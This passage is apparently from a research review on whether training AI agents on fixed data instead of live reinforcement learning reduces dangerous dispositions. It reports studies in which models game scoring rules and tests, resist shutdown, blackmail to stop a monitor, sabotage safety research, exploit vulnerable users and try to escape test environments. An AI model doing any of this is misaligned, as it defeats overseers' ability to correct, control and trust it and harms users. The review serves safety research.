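Training in weekly rounds gives the robot 83 per cent of what it would gain by training after every trip. That figure depends on the assumed odds, but in general, once a round is short compared with the time between discoveries, making it shorter adds little.

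The Online Decision Transformer is near the bottom of this table, with one episode in each round. A developer could fingerprint the stored episodes before every 300 updates and describe each set of updates as a separate training run on fixed data.

Lanchantin and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, which did as well when trained on occasional batches of its own new answers as when updated continually.

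### Is the live phase cheap?

The table compares the two phases in the cases with published counts.

| Agent and task | Fixed-data phase and result | Live phase and result | Live training from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL, four ant mazes | 1 million updates: 47 | 1 million steps: 95 | 0 |
| Cal-QL, turning a pen | 20,000 updates: 79 | 300,000 steps: 99 | 11 |
| Online Decision Transformer, hopper | log of 1 million steps: 67 | 200,000 steps: 98 | 67 |
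| Warm start, fitting a block | log of 17,000 steps: 13 of 20 | 8,000 steps: 20 of 20 | – |
| VPT, iron pickaxe | 70,000 hours of video: none | about 200,000 hours of play: over 80% | none |

An offline update and a live step take different amounts of computation, so these ratios don't compare computing power. Even so, the live phase isn't always short. VPT played for nearly three times as many hours as its training videos lasted, although the clone went through those videos 30 times. Newer work in simulation still uses many live steps. One experiment in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a million offline updates with 300,000 live steps.

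Offline training reduces the need for live training most when it produces a policy that already succeeds sometimes. The robot arm fit the block 13 times in 20, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. The first Minecraft clone almost never smelted iron, and it didn't learn to in more than a million episodes.

Live training also requires an environment where the agent can practise. VPT's 200,000 hours of play amount to about 23 years, which is feasible only because a developer can run many copies of a game at once. A company with physical robots needs a fleet of them, or a task short enough to repeat hundreds of times a day. For web agents, the obstacle may be search fees, as it was for OffSeeker.

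Someone or something must also score each attempt. A game can count the items in a player's inventory, and a test suite can check whether a program works. Nobody can score legal advice or a business strategy as quickly, because the results may take years to appear and may have other causes.

Finally, the agent will fail while it learns. Nakamoto and colleagues measured this by averaging an agent's shortfall over the whole live phase, on a scale where 0 is perfect from the start and 1 is the worst possible. Cal-QL scored 0.22 and soft actor-critic trained from scratch scored 0.96, so an offline phase prevents most but not all of the failures. *Physical AI* recommends that developers report safety incidents and human interventions along with success rates.

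Developers could hardly use live training for surgery, running an electricity grid or managing a year-long project, because software can't both score and repeat this work cheaply. A ban on live training would therefore hold them back less in these fields than in work that meets both conditions, such as programming. A short live phase would also be easiest to add to such work after an inspection.

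## Tests for unwanted dispositions in models trained on fixed data

An agent that becomes competent without live training might still lack unwanted dispositions, such as a tendency to exploit a scoring rule or resist shutdown. Scores on games and benchmarks can't show whether it has them. Researchers get more useful evidence by giving offline agents a wrong reward to see how they behave despite it, and by training language models on narrow sets of bad examples to see how far the misconduct spreads.

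### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on standard logs after replacing the rewards. The new rewards were all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, the Decision Transformer, and two provably pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI.

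The clearest results come from the hopper, a simulated robot that should move forward as fast as it can without falling. ATAC agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than both the logged behaviour and an agent trained to imitate it, and they sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. They also kept the hopper upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

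For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and the recording stops when it falls. If the reward is reversed, the robot loses 1 point for each upright step. With a discount γ of 0.9, staying upright forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If falling ended the penalties, it would be worth −1, so the agent should fall at once. But the data includes nothing from after a fall, so a pessimistic algorithm assigns a very low value to whatever comes next. If it assumes −3 a step, falling is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−30) = −28. The agent therefore stays upright, even though it loses points for doing so.

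Li and colleagues prove a general version. Write μ(s, a) for the share of the log in which an agent took action a in situation s. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the return under whatever reward it receives, subject to

E[ Σ γᵗ · 1( μ(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 ) ] ≤ 0

where 1(…) equals 1 for a step that the log doesn't contain and 0 otherwise. The constraint covers the agent's whole future, so the agent avoids actions that lead out of the log later on. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. A behavioural clone lacks it, because each action it copies may be in the log and still lead to a place where the recording stopped.

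A grid containing a key (worth 1) and lava (worth −1) illustrates the difference. Recorded episodes ended early when an agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm found the key with all three wrong rewards, but the behavioral clone failed.

Staying within the log helps only if the log is biased towards good behaviour. In most of the hopper logs, longer episodes have higher returns because a fall ends the episode. Logs from expert agents have a different favourable bias, since an agent can stay within them only by acting like an expert. Where neither bias exists, the effect mostly disappears. Every episode of the simulated cheetah lasts 1,000 steps, however well the cheetah runs. On its non-expert logs, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the logged behaviour or a clone of it. Wrong rewards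 also hurt performance on hopper and walker logs that mixed many policies, because agents could stay within the data in several ways, some of them poor.

Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely when trained on the walker logs with wrong rewards, while the Decision Transformer often performed about equally well with any reward.

In 15 robot-arm tasks, each log contained 10 episodes from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of it. With random rewards, a failed episode that ran for the full 500 steps generally collected more reward than a quick success. ATAC and PSPI still tended to match or beat behavior cloning on new goals. The exceptions were mainly tasks where they did worse than cloning even with the true reward.

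Li and colleagues propose measuring a log's favourable bias as

J* / ( J* − J_worst )

where J* is the best possible true return and J_worst is the lowest true return from training on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the bias is 5. If that agent gets nothing, the bias is 1.

For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues removed the hopper and walker records that marked a fall as the end of an episode. With such a record, the algorithm in the calculation above would count nothing after a fall, and the reversed reward would then favour falling. The good behaviour therefore depends partly on how people record endings in the log.

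These results also weaken some of the earlier evidence that offline agents are competent. A high score on the hopper or walker task shows that an agent behaves well, but part of the score may come from keeping to behavior found in the logged data rather than from pursuing the reward. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train agents on wrong rewards to separate the two effects.

### A safeguard, or an aim nobody specified

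The survival instinct may help people use fixed data to make agents safer. Li and colleagues prove that if a log covers only safe situations, and some safe policy can stay within it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably stay safe whatever its reward. They tested this on a safety benchmark by deleting every record with a safety cost and then running ATAC and PSPI unchanged. The agents did about as well as the best specialised method for each task and mostly incurred low safety costs, except on a group of circling tasks. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

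The same mechanism can also be worrying, because the agent acts over the long term to bring about something that its designers never asked for, and keeps doing so when they change the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's recordings stop whenever an operator presses the off switch. With no data on what follows a shutdown, a pessimistic algorithm could assign shutdown as low a value as a fall. If some operators drove the robot away from people who were reaching for the switch, the log would also contain a way to avoid shutdown. Li and colleagues didn't test anything like this, but their argument seems to imply that it could happen. Developers could probably prevent it by recording shutdown as an ordinary ending with a known value.

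The right reading depends on the log. The agent stays close to whatever the log contains, including misconduct. Li and colleagues warn that a log's bias can conflict with what the user wants, and then even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. A log large enough to train a general agent would probably also be diverse, which weakens this tendency and makes the agent more sensitive to mistakes in the reward. Their experiments covered simulated robots, so it's unclear how much of this applies to language models, which developers usually fine-tune without an explicit penalty on untried actions.

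### Misconduct learned from fixed examples

Language models provide more direct evidence, because fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples can change their behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of simple questions unrelated to code, in some cases praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure code almost never did this, and neither did models trained on similar insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter.

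*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used much less harmful examples. It fine-tuned models on just over 1,000 demonstrations of gaming a scoring rule on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then gamed scoring rules in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown. A model can therefore learn to resist shutdown from a fixed dataset that contains no examples of resisting it. These short tests measured what a model says or attempts in artificial scenarios, and they don't establish that it would pursue such an aim for long.

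Mixing bad examples with harmless ones may hide misalignment from ordinary tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers rewrote the questions to mention the sea or fishing, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time to a prompt about making quick money in the maritime industry.

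The effect was larger when insecure code was mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | No cue, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Cue, 20% insecure code | Cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

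A regulator who tested only the finished model with ordinary questions would probably have passed it. Training the model on up to 10,000 good conversations after training it on the insecure code didn't fully remove the problem.

Emergent misalignment is not inevitable, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, and stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93 per cent of task performance. With medical training data, stopping early prevented the spread to untruthful answers in only 67 per cent of cases. These results are encouraging for developers who watch for the problem, but the conditional cases above show that it can be hard to detect.

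### Correct outcomes with bad reasoning

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a post by Azarbal and co-workers, describes an experiment in which keeping only training examples with correct outcomes did not prevent reward hacking.

The researchers gave a model programming problems with a faulty test, along with a system prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing special code to pass that test. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples, many of which they checked by hand. They then trained models on those examples without that system prompt.

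Training GPT-4o on final answers that were all honest, but without the original prompt, raised its rate of cheating. The same training lowered the rate in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before. Every model tested cheated more after this training than after training on the honest answers with the original prompt attached.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each answer. About half of the reasoning traces contained a mention of a test case, 32 per cent an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent a claim that a test was wrong. The model seems to have learned to think about the tests as well as to answer honestly, and thinking about the tests sometimes led it to cheat. Readers of the post suggested checking this explanation by training on the answers alone, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The dataset was also very small, at 146 examples,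 but the result is still a problem for inspectors because a filter based only on outcomes would have approved every example.

### Misconduct after live training

The best-known comparison from live training is Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). The researchers used extra training documents or a prompt to tell a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also co-operated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. The most reliable remedy was an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during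 training that cheating is acceptable in this case. A model trained this way still cheats, but it mostly doesn't develop the other bad behaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and a prompt hinted at both tricks. Training lasted only 24 updates of four problems each.

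The evaluations covered eight kinds of misconduct in long conversations, plus two staged situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In the other, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague to gain influence. The five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Two controls suggest that the cheating caused the misconduct. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase, and misalignment stayed low in an environment with the loopholes closed. An inoculation prompt also brought the scores close to those of models that never cheated.

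Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model before live training by training it on a fixed set of about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to endorse this view, even under hostile questioning. After the same live training, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had never seen the documents. The documents also caused some misconduct in the blackmail scenario before any live training. A fixed dataset can therefore change how a model responds to later reinforcement learning, and what the model says about cheating does not reliably predict the direction of the change.

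Live training can also teach a model to mistreat only some users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models to please simulated users. Half the users rewarded harmful encouragement or flattery, and the prompts contained clues about which users these were. Some models learned to exploit these vulnerable users while treating the others well.

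Larger models selectively exploited users less when the prompt presented them as a therapist (the correlation with size was −0.84), but more when they gave general advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72). In the therapy setting, two base models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, so the protection seems to come from safety training rather than size. Tests run before reinforcement learning didn't reliably predict which models would end up exploiting users.

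### What has appeared under each kind of training

The table sorts the misconduct by the training that came immediately before it.

| Behaviour | After training on fixed data | After live reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming tests or scoring rules | *School of Reward Hacks*; Azarbal | MacDiarmid and colleagues; Jose and Stastny |
| Misconduct unrelated to the training task | Betley and colleagues; Dubiński and colleagues | MacDiarmid and colleagues; Jose and Stastny |
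| Acting to stop a monitoring system | Jose and Stastny, from documents alone | Jose and Stastny |
| Attempting to evade shutdown | *School of Reward Hacks* | – |
| Sabotaging safety research | – | MacDiarmid and colleagues |
| Exploiting only vulnerable users | – | Eshuijs and colleagues |

A dash means only that these experiments don't report the behaviour. Most of the fixed-data studies didn't give their models a safety project to sabotage or a vulnerable user to exploit.

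A more important difference is how the misconduct began. The fixed-data models mostly learned from examples of bad behaviour or bad reasoning that someone had put in the dataset. Eshuijs and colleagues gave their models no harmful examples, but several that showed no selective exploitation at the start developed it because it earned reward. This supports the first reason for fixing data in advance, that a model learning by live trial and error can discover misconduct nobody demonstrated. The support is limited because a second model can learn that misconduct from a log of the first model's behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that removing episodes of cheating from a production pipeline didn't remove the misalignment in models trained afterwards.

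Training in rounds doesn't prevent such discoveries either. Eshuijs and colleagues adapted their environments from a study by Williams and colleagues (2025), which collected 160 conversations per round and trained only on the 10 highest-reward and 10 lowest-reward ones. Williams and colleagues found that manipulation and deception emerged reliably, even when few users were vulnerable. A rule that covers only single training runs would permit this procedure.

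Fixed data could even be worse than live training in one respect. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that live training can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes. Safety training makes harmful actions rare, so the model is seldom rewarded for them. A dataset of harmful examples bypasses this protection, because the model learns from them however unlikely it was to produce them itself. Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test this comparison, since they trained their models only with live reinforcement learning.

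Askin and colleagues come closest to varying only the training regime. They first made a teacher model misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad advice or bad critiques. A student then learned from the teacher on harmless prompts in one of three ways. It imitated the teacher's written answers, matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word in those answers, or wrote its own answers while the teacher scored each word. The prompts, batch size and number of updates were the same in all three. A filter removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text. For students based on Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the percentage of test answers that were coherent but misaligned.

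| Model | Trained on general prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Student matching the teacher's probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Student writing its own answers | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The student started at 6.7 per cent misalignment and the teacher at 83.3 per cent. All three methods passed a lot of misalignment on to the student. Having the student write its own answers did not protect it or put it at much greater risk. The subject of the prompts had a larger effect than who wrote the answers.

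Supporting a rule about committed data would still require comparing two methods that differ only in who wrote the answers. No two of these three methods do, because the amount of information from the teacher also changes. The student that wrote its own answers also received a teacher's scores, with no reward for anything it achieved in the world. Dubiński and colleagues found that, with inoculation prompts, models fine-tuned on their own answers tended to show less conditional misalignment than models fine-tuned on answers from elsewhere, though they still showed some. This fits the argument about safety training, but the self-written answers were also a fixed dataset.

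A cleaner experiment would adapt Ostrovski and colleagues' pairing of an active and a passive agent to language models and test both for misconduct as well as skill.

### The incentive to shift one's own data

Live training may also favour actions because of their effect on later training data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) analysed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks could improve its score by learning its users' tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict, even though its designers may want only the first.

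Suppose pestering customers loses the delivery robot 1 point today, because it wastes time, but earns 3 extra points tomorrow, because regular customers have learned to give high ratings. If each update uses only today's points, the robot should learn not to pester. Over two days, however, pestering gains 2 points. Suppose also that the company trains several robots in separate cities and occasionally replaces the lowest-scoring robots with copies of the highest-scoring ones. Robots that pester will have higher totals, so the company will keep copying them, even though no single update rewards pestering.

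Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which an action that increases immediate reward makes the next situation worse. They found that an outer loop that selects and copies learners could make them sacrifice immediate reward to improve their later situations, although the designers had meant them to be short-sighted. To prevent this, they proposed regularly moving learners between environments so that a learner doesn't benefit from the changes it has made. The result helps explain why Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between saved versions of a model by their performance in the world.

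A fixed log removes a policy's incentive to influence its later data during training, because nothing the policy does can change the log. In live training, the policy after each round affects the data for the next, so it can improve its later scores by changing that data. If a company collects a new log after each deployment, the policy from one training run can still affect the data for the next run.

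The robot can still learn pestering from operators who did it. If the log records customers' later moods and ratings, the robot can also learn pestering that is rewarded only the next day, because the Bellman backup passes the value of those ratings back to the earlier pestering. A rule about committed data therefore removes the incentive to shift the training data but can leave the behaviour in place.

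### Measuring goal-directedness

The experiments above test for particular kinds of misconduct. With a general measure of goal-directedness, researchers could in principle compare offline and live agents without having to guess what each might do wrong.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision, the measure is

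max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log( 1/|A| ) ]

where |A| is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does. The policy π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under the supposed goal. A larger β means a more determined pursuit of it.

At situation B in the three-episode log, going up is worth 10 and going down is worth 0. An agent that always goes up scores ln 2, or 0.69, because assuming the goal removes all uncertainty about its action. An agent that goes up nine times in ten scores 0.37, and one that goes up half the time scores 0.

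The measure depends on behaviour and a model of the environment, not on the training method, so researchers could apply it to existing offline agents. The hopper agents trained on reversed rewards would be a good case. They would presumably score low for the goal they were given and high for staying upright, which would quantify an aim that nobody specified. The measure is difficult to calculate for complicated systems, and someone has to propose the candidate goals or search for them.

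In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measure how well a model performs each part of a task separately, calculate how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that with its actual performance. Most of the models they tested did worse than their abilities predicted, and the shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks. This comparison separates willingness from skill, which an ordinary benchmark can't do. But it only covers goals that a user has assigned, so a model that diligently follows instructions could score as high as a dangerous one.

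Neither paper compares models trained on fixed data with models trained live. Everitt and colleagues tested commercial language models, whose developers generally combine both kinds of training, so their results can't be attributed to either kind alone.

A narrower measure is how much power an agent gains. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used text adventures in which annotators had labelled each choice for deception, harm and gains in money or influence. On a scale where random play scores 100, agents that had learned by playing for points scored 164 for seeking power, and a language model that hadn't trained on the games scored 101. But the language model also barely outscored random play in the games, with 12.8 points against 12.0, while the trained agents got 29.7. An agent that plays badly may gain little power whatever its disposition, so these results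 aren't evidence that live training causes power-seeking. A fairer test would train an offline agent on the live agents' logs until it won about as many points, then compare how much power each had sought.

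## Arguments over whether live feedback is the source of the danger

Experiments haven't settled whether live training produces worse dispositions than training on fixed data, so researchers still argue about it largely from first principles. Some who distrust reinforcement learning worry about the model's freedom to explore, while others object to rewarding it for outcomes at all. Fixing the data addresses the first worry much better than the second, because it limits exploration but leaves outcome rewards in place.

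### Room to roam

The forum writer porby argues that the label "reinforcement learning" matters less than how widely the optimiser, the process that adjusts the network, can search for solutions. Suppose a two-legged robot has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. If its designers reward only arrival at the top, they reward any behaviour that gets it there, including exploiting a fault in the physics simulator to launch the robot across the map. If they reward the correct placement of every toe, training can produce little except a normal walk. On this account, the danger comes from solutions that the designers allowed but did not foresee.

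The label is a poor guide because an engineer can write plain imitation as reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model samples an action a, and training changes the weights by r(a) · ∇ log π(a), where r(a) is the reward and ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes a more likely. Let the reward be 1/π(a*) when the model happens to pick the logged action a*, and zero otherwise. The average update is then

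π(a*) · ( 1/π(a*) ) · ∇ log π(a*) = ∇ log π(a*)

which is exactly the update for imitating a*. The model samples its own actions throughout, but it has no more freedom than a clone.

In porby's view, an immutable dataset gives the optimiser much less room to explore, which makes many of the apparent risks of reinforcement learning less likely. The size of this reduction depends on which trips were logged. Suppose the delivery robot's city has ten forks in a row, each with two roads that meet again before the next fork. Two logged trips that took opposite roads at every fork cover every stretch of road, so a value-learning algorithm can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, although the operators drove only two of them. If the two trips differed at only three forks, it can choose among eight.

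The log doesn't show in either case that the robot could cut through a car park. Offline training does keep a system away from actions nobody tried, at least if the algorithm is pessimistic. But the number of possible combinations of logged actions grows quickly with the variety of the log, and a log large enough to train a general agent would be very varied. Practice in a learned simulator expands the options further, since the policy can try the car park there.

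porby also thinks that nobody can train a system by completely unguided search, because it would almost never stumble on a distant reward. Methods that work get a lot of guidance, for example from the rules of a game. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts this about the extremes but thinks that a system can have enough structure to learn and enough freedom to surprise its designers. MuZero, a program that learned chess through self-play, is one of his examples. Nobody could work out its strategies from its source code.

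porby replies that we can still be confident that MuZero won't develop ambitions outside chess. That seems right, but the confidence comes from the narrowness of the game. An agent that works with email, code and the web has no comparable boundary, whether it learned from a log or from live practice.

### Exploring without known answers

Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning is unpredictable because some outputs are better than others but nobody knows the ideal output, even afterwards, so the system has to explore and then exploit what it finds. A language model trained only to predict internet text will continue an ordinary prompt in an ordinary way. An observer can predict little about what a system such as AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, will do, except that it will probably win.

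Offline reinforcement learning has the first two of these features but not the third, at least during training. The log contains scores, not correct answers, and the algorithm has to infer which untried combination would score best. An inspector who has read every episode still can't easily predict what the trained agent will do, because that would mean solving the same optimisation problem. For example, few people would have guessed that the simulated hopper would stay upright under a reversed reward. Offline agents therefore seem less predictable than clones. They are probably more predictable than agents that explore freely, though nobody has measured this well.

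Fixed data has a clearer advantage in scoring. Software that scores live training has to work quickly, usually without human help, while the model's behaviour keeps shifting towards whatever the software wrongly scores highly. With a log, scoring can take months, people can check the results, and the episodes don't change in response to the scores. The advantage is smaller once training ends, because an agent that seeks the highest score may still act in ways that the log barely covers. Offline training can therefore postpone the shift to unfamiliar behaviour until the agent is in use.

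Byrnes also expects that very capable systems will need reinforcement learning. His test case is an AI that thinks of a new kind of business, founds the company and grows it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. If the idea has to be new, no log can contain it. He points out that Jeff Bezos didn't learn to run Amazon from records of millions of earlier companies. If Byrnes is right, avoiding reinforcement learning means not building such systems. That would be a serious objection to a plan for making them safe, but supporters of a tool-only restriction would welcome that result.

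Byrnes also gave a smaller example, a version of chess in which rooks and bishops can move at most four squares, and asked how anyone could build a superhuman player for it without reinforcement learning. Another writer suggested editing the rules in an old chess engine and lowering the value it gives those pieces. The engine's search would still work. Byrnes conceded that he had picked a bad example. A system that can simulate the results of its moves may need no training to pursue a goal well, and a restriction on training data doesn't limit that kind of search.

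### Staying near human behaviour

Samuel Marks, another safety researcher, defends agents built by imitation with an analogy to pictures. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur. But a model trained to reproduce ordinary pictures will produce a normal-looking cat when given the caption "cat". Marks would likewise prefer an agent that produces a normal-looking course of action with a high score to one that searches for whatever scores highest.

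He sees several advantages in training such agents on human records. The agents can't break anything while they train. The records contain values that the reward omits. If no human operator ever knocked over a vase, an imitator is unlikely to do so even when the reward ignores vases. The agents should also come up with fewer new behaviours, including deception and resistance to shutdown.

Whether learning from a fixed log is safer depends mostly on who produced the log. If an agent trained by live reinforcement learning produced it, the log will contain whatever that agent discovered. Critics object more generally that a developer can train a policy by reinforcement learning and then train another to imitate it, and they see no reason the imitator would be safer. It may be safer if the developer first removes the bad episodes, or if some of the first agent's hidden tendencies don't show up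 in its behaviour, but switching to imitation doesn't guarantee either. The objection is decisive against a rule that only requires the data to exist before training, but much weaker against one that also requires the data to come from humans.

An imitator trained on human data can still outperform the people it learned from. Suppose experts each make a mistake at one step in ten, at random, and a task has 20 steps. An expert would finish without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). An imitator that always picked the experts' most common action would make no mistakes. At each step it would do what experts usually do, but it would complete the whole task far more reliably than any of them.

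Marks accepts that imitation limits an agent to roughly the level of the best humans, and he suggests adding a live phase in which the agent also imitates its own successful episodes. He expects new behaviour to spread slowly enough for people to notice and correct it. The speed depends heavily on how the developer selects episodes. Suppose a deceptive trick earns the highest reward and first appears in one episode in 1,000. If each round of training imitates only the best tenth of the latest episodes, the trick's share rises tenfold each round, from 0.1 per cent to 1, 10 and then 100 per cent. Marks also suggests reserving a fixed share of the data, perhaps half, for the original human episodes. The trick's share then rises to 0.5, 2.5 and 12.5 per cent over three rounds and can't exceed 50 per cent. The human data slows the spread, but people still have only three or four rounds to catch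 the trick.

Marks also acknowledges that agents built by imitation could have hidden goals. A network might imitate people by planning a few steps ahead in a model of the world, and a small change in how far it plans could lead to behaviour that no person would choose. It might also behave well in training for reasons that won't hold afterwards. Marks says that building agents by imitation doesn't solve many problems of this kind, and using a fixed dataset doesn't solve them either.

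Nadav Brandes, in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, also prefers models that learn by predicting human text. He argues that they face little pressure to exceed human level and that training gives them no incentive to plan ahead or lie strategically. People can also read the reasoning of a system built from many such predictions. Open-ended reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards planning directly. It also rewards reasoning only for its result, so a model could learn to write text that looks like sound logic but carries other information.

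*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues against rewarding outcomes, regardless of when they occurred. An offline algorithm also rewards planning if it passes the value of a sale back to the sentences that led to it. Someone persuaded by the paper should therefore want to restrict the use of scores in training, because a rule based on when the data was generated would still allow most of what worries Brandes.

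### Agency inside prediction

Some readers concluded from the Decision Transformer that tool AIs are secretly agents, since a network trained only to predict logged data will pursue a high score when a user asks for one. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a related point about GPT-3, an early large language model that learned to imitate agents by predicting text offline.

One reply accepts that prediction produces some goal-directedness, because a model has to simulate goal-directed people to predict what they write. But the training objective also penalises the model for giving too little probability to anything people write, including aimless remarks. By contrast, repeatedly reinforcing the model's own best samples raises their quality and reduces their variety, which makes the model more goal-directed. The Online Decision Transformer fits this account, since live training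 made it less responsive to requests for low returns. But offline algorithms that maximise value can narrow behaviour in the same way, so the reply is a better defence of plain prediction than of fixed data.

Gwern argues mainly that people will turn tools into agents because agents are worth more. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, and the better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

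Agents with live feedback can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has 100 trips to compare the average travel times over two bridges, and trip times vary with a standard deviation of 1 minute on one bridge and 9 minutes on the other. With 50 trips over each, the variance of the estimated difference is 1/50 + 81/50 = 1.64. A learner that notices the difference in variability and makes 90 of its trips over the less predictable bridge reduces the variance to 1/10 + 81/90 = 1.00. A developer with an evenly divided log would need 164 trips to match that. A rich company could easily afford the 64 extra trips, but fixed data requires a much larger increase when nobody knows in advance which situations the log should include.

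None of this shows that live feedback is harmless. Gwern's argument is mainly about competition, and it implies that a tool-only restriction would be hard to sustain whatever training method it targeted. It also suggests that developers limited to fixed datasets would include records of agents' behavior in them.

Ryan Greenblatt, also a safety researcher, argues that avoiding reinforcement learning could increase the danger if the resulting system has to be just as useful. A very useful system probably has to be a competent agent with some awareness of its own abilities, and it has to get those skills from somewhere. Without reinforcement learning, a developer may need a much smarter model to do the same work, and Greenblatt thinks much of the danger grows with how smart the model is.

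Greenblatt's premise is weaker where good logged data exists. DeepSeek's distilled model outscored its counterpart trained with live feedback, so learning from fixed data didn't require a smarter student, though it did require a stronger teacher. Greenblatt's argument is therefore more convincing for frontier models, which have no stronger teacher to learn from.

He would rather restrict reinforcement learning that leads a model to strategies people can't understand, or that uses outcome scores the model can and often does exploit. He worries less about people reading a whole episode and judging it. This distinction is different from the one between live and fixed data, since a log can contain exploitable scores and a live run can use careful human ratings.

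### The pauses of 2026

Developers had to act on some of these questions after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while staff tested safeguards and used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had pointed to these environments as a source of the problem.

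Anthropic gives the more detailed account of the cause. It found that environments in which a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misconduct. In February it discarded three days of one model's training because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings.

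To test the explanation, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several released models misbehaved less.

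This is good evidence that faulty rewards in live training can cause serious misconduct, but not that live feedback is harmful in itself, because Anthropic didn't train a model on a fixed record of the same environments. The released models also went through reinforcement learning, but in better environments, and they behaved better. Anthropic found that some training environments designed for alignment can reduce cheating. The company also says cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment or of the summer's incidents.

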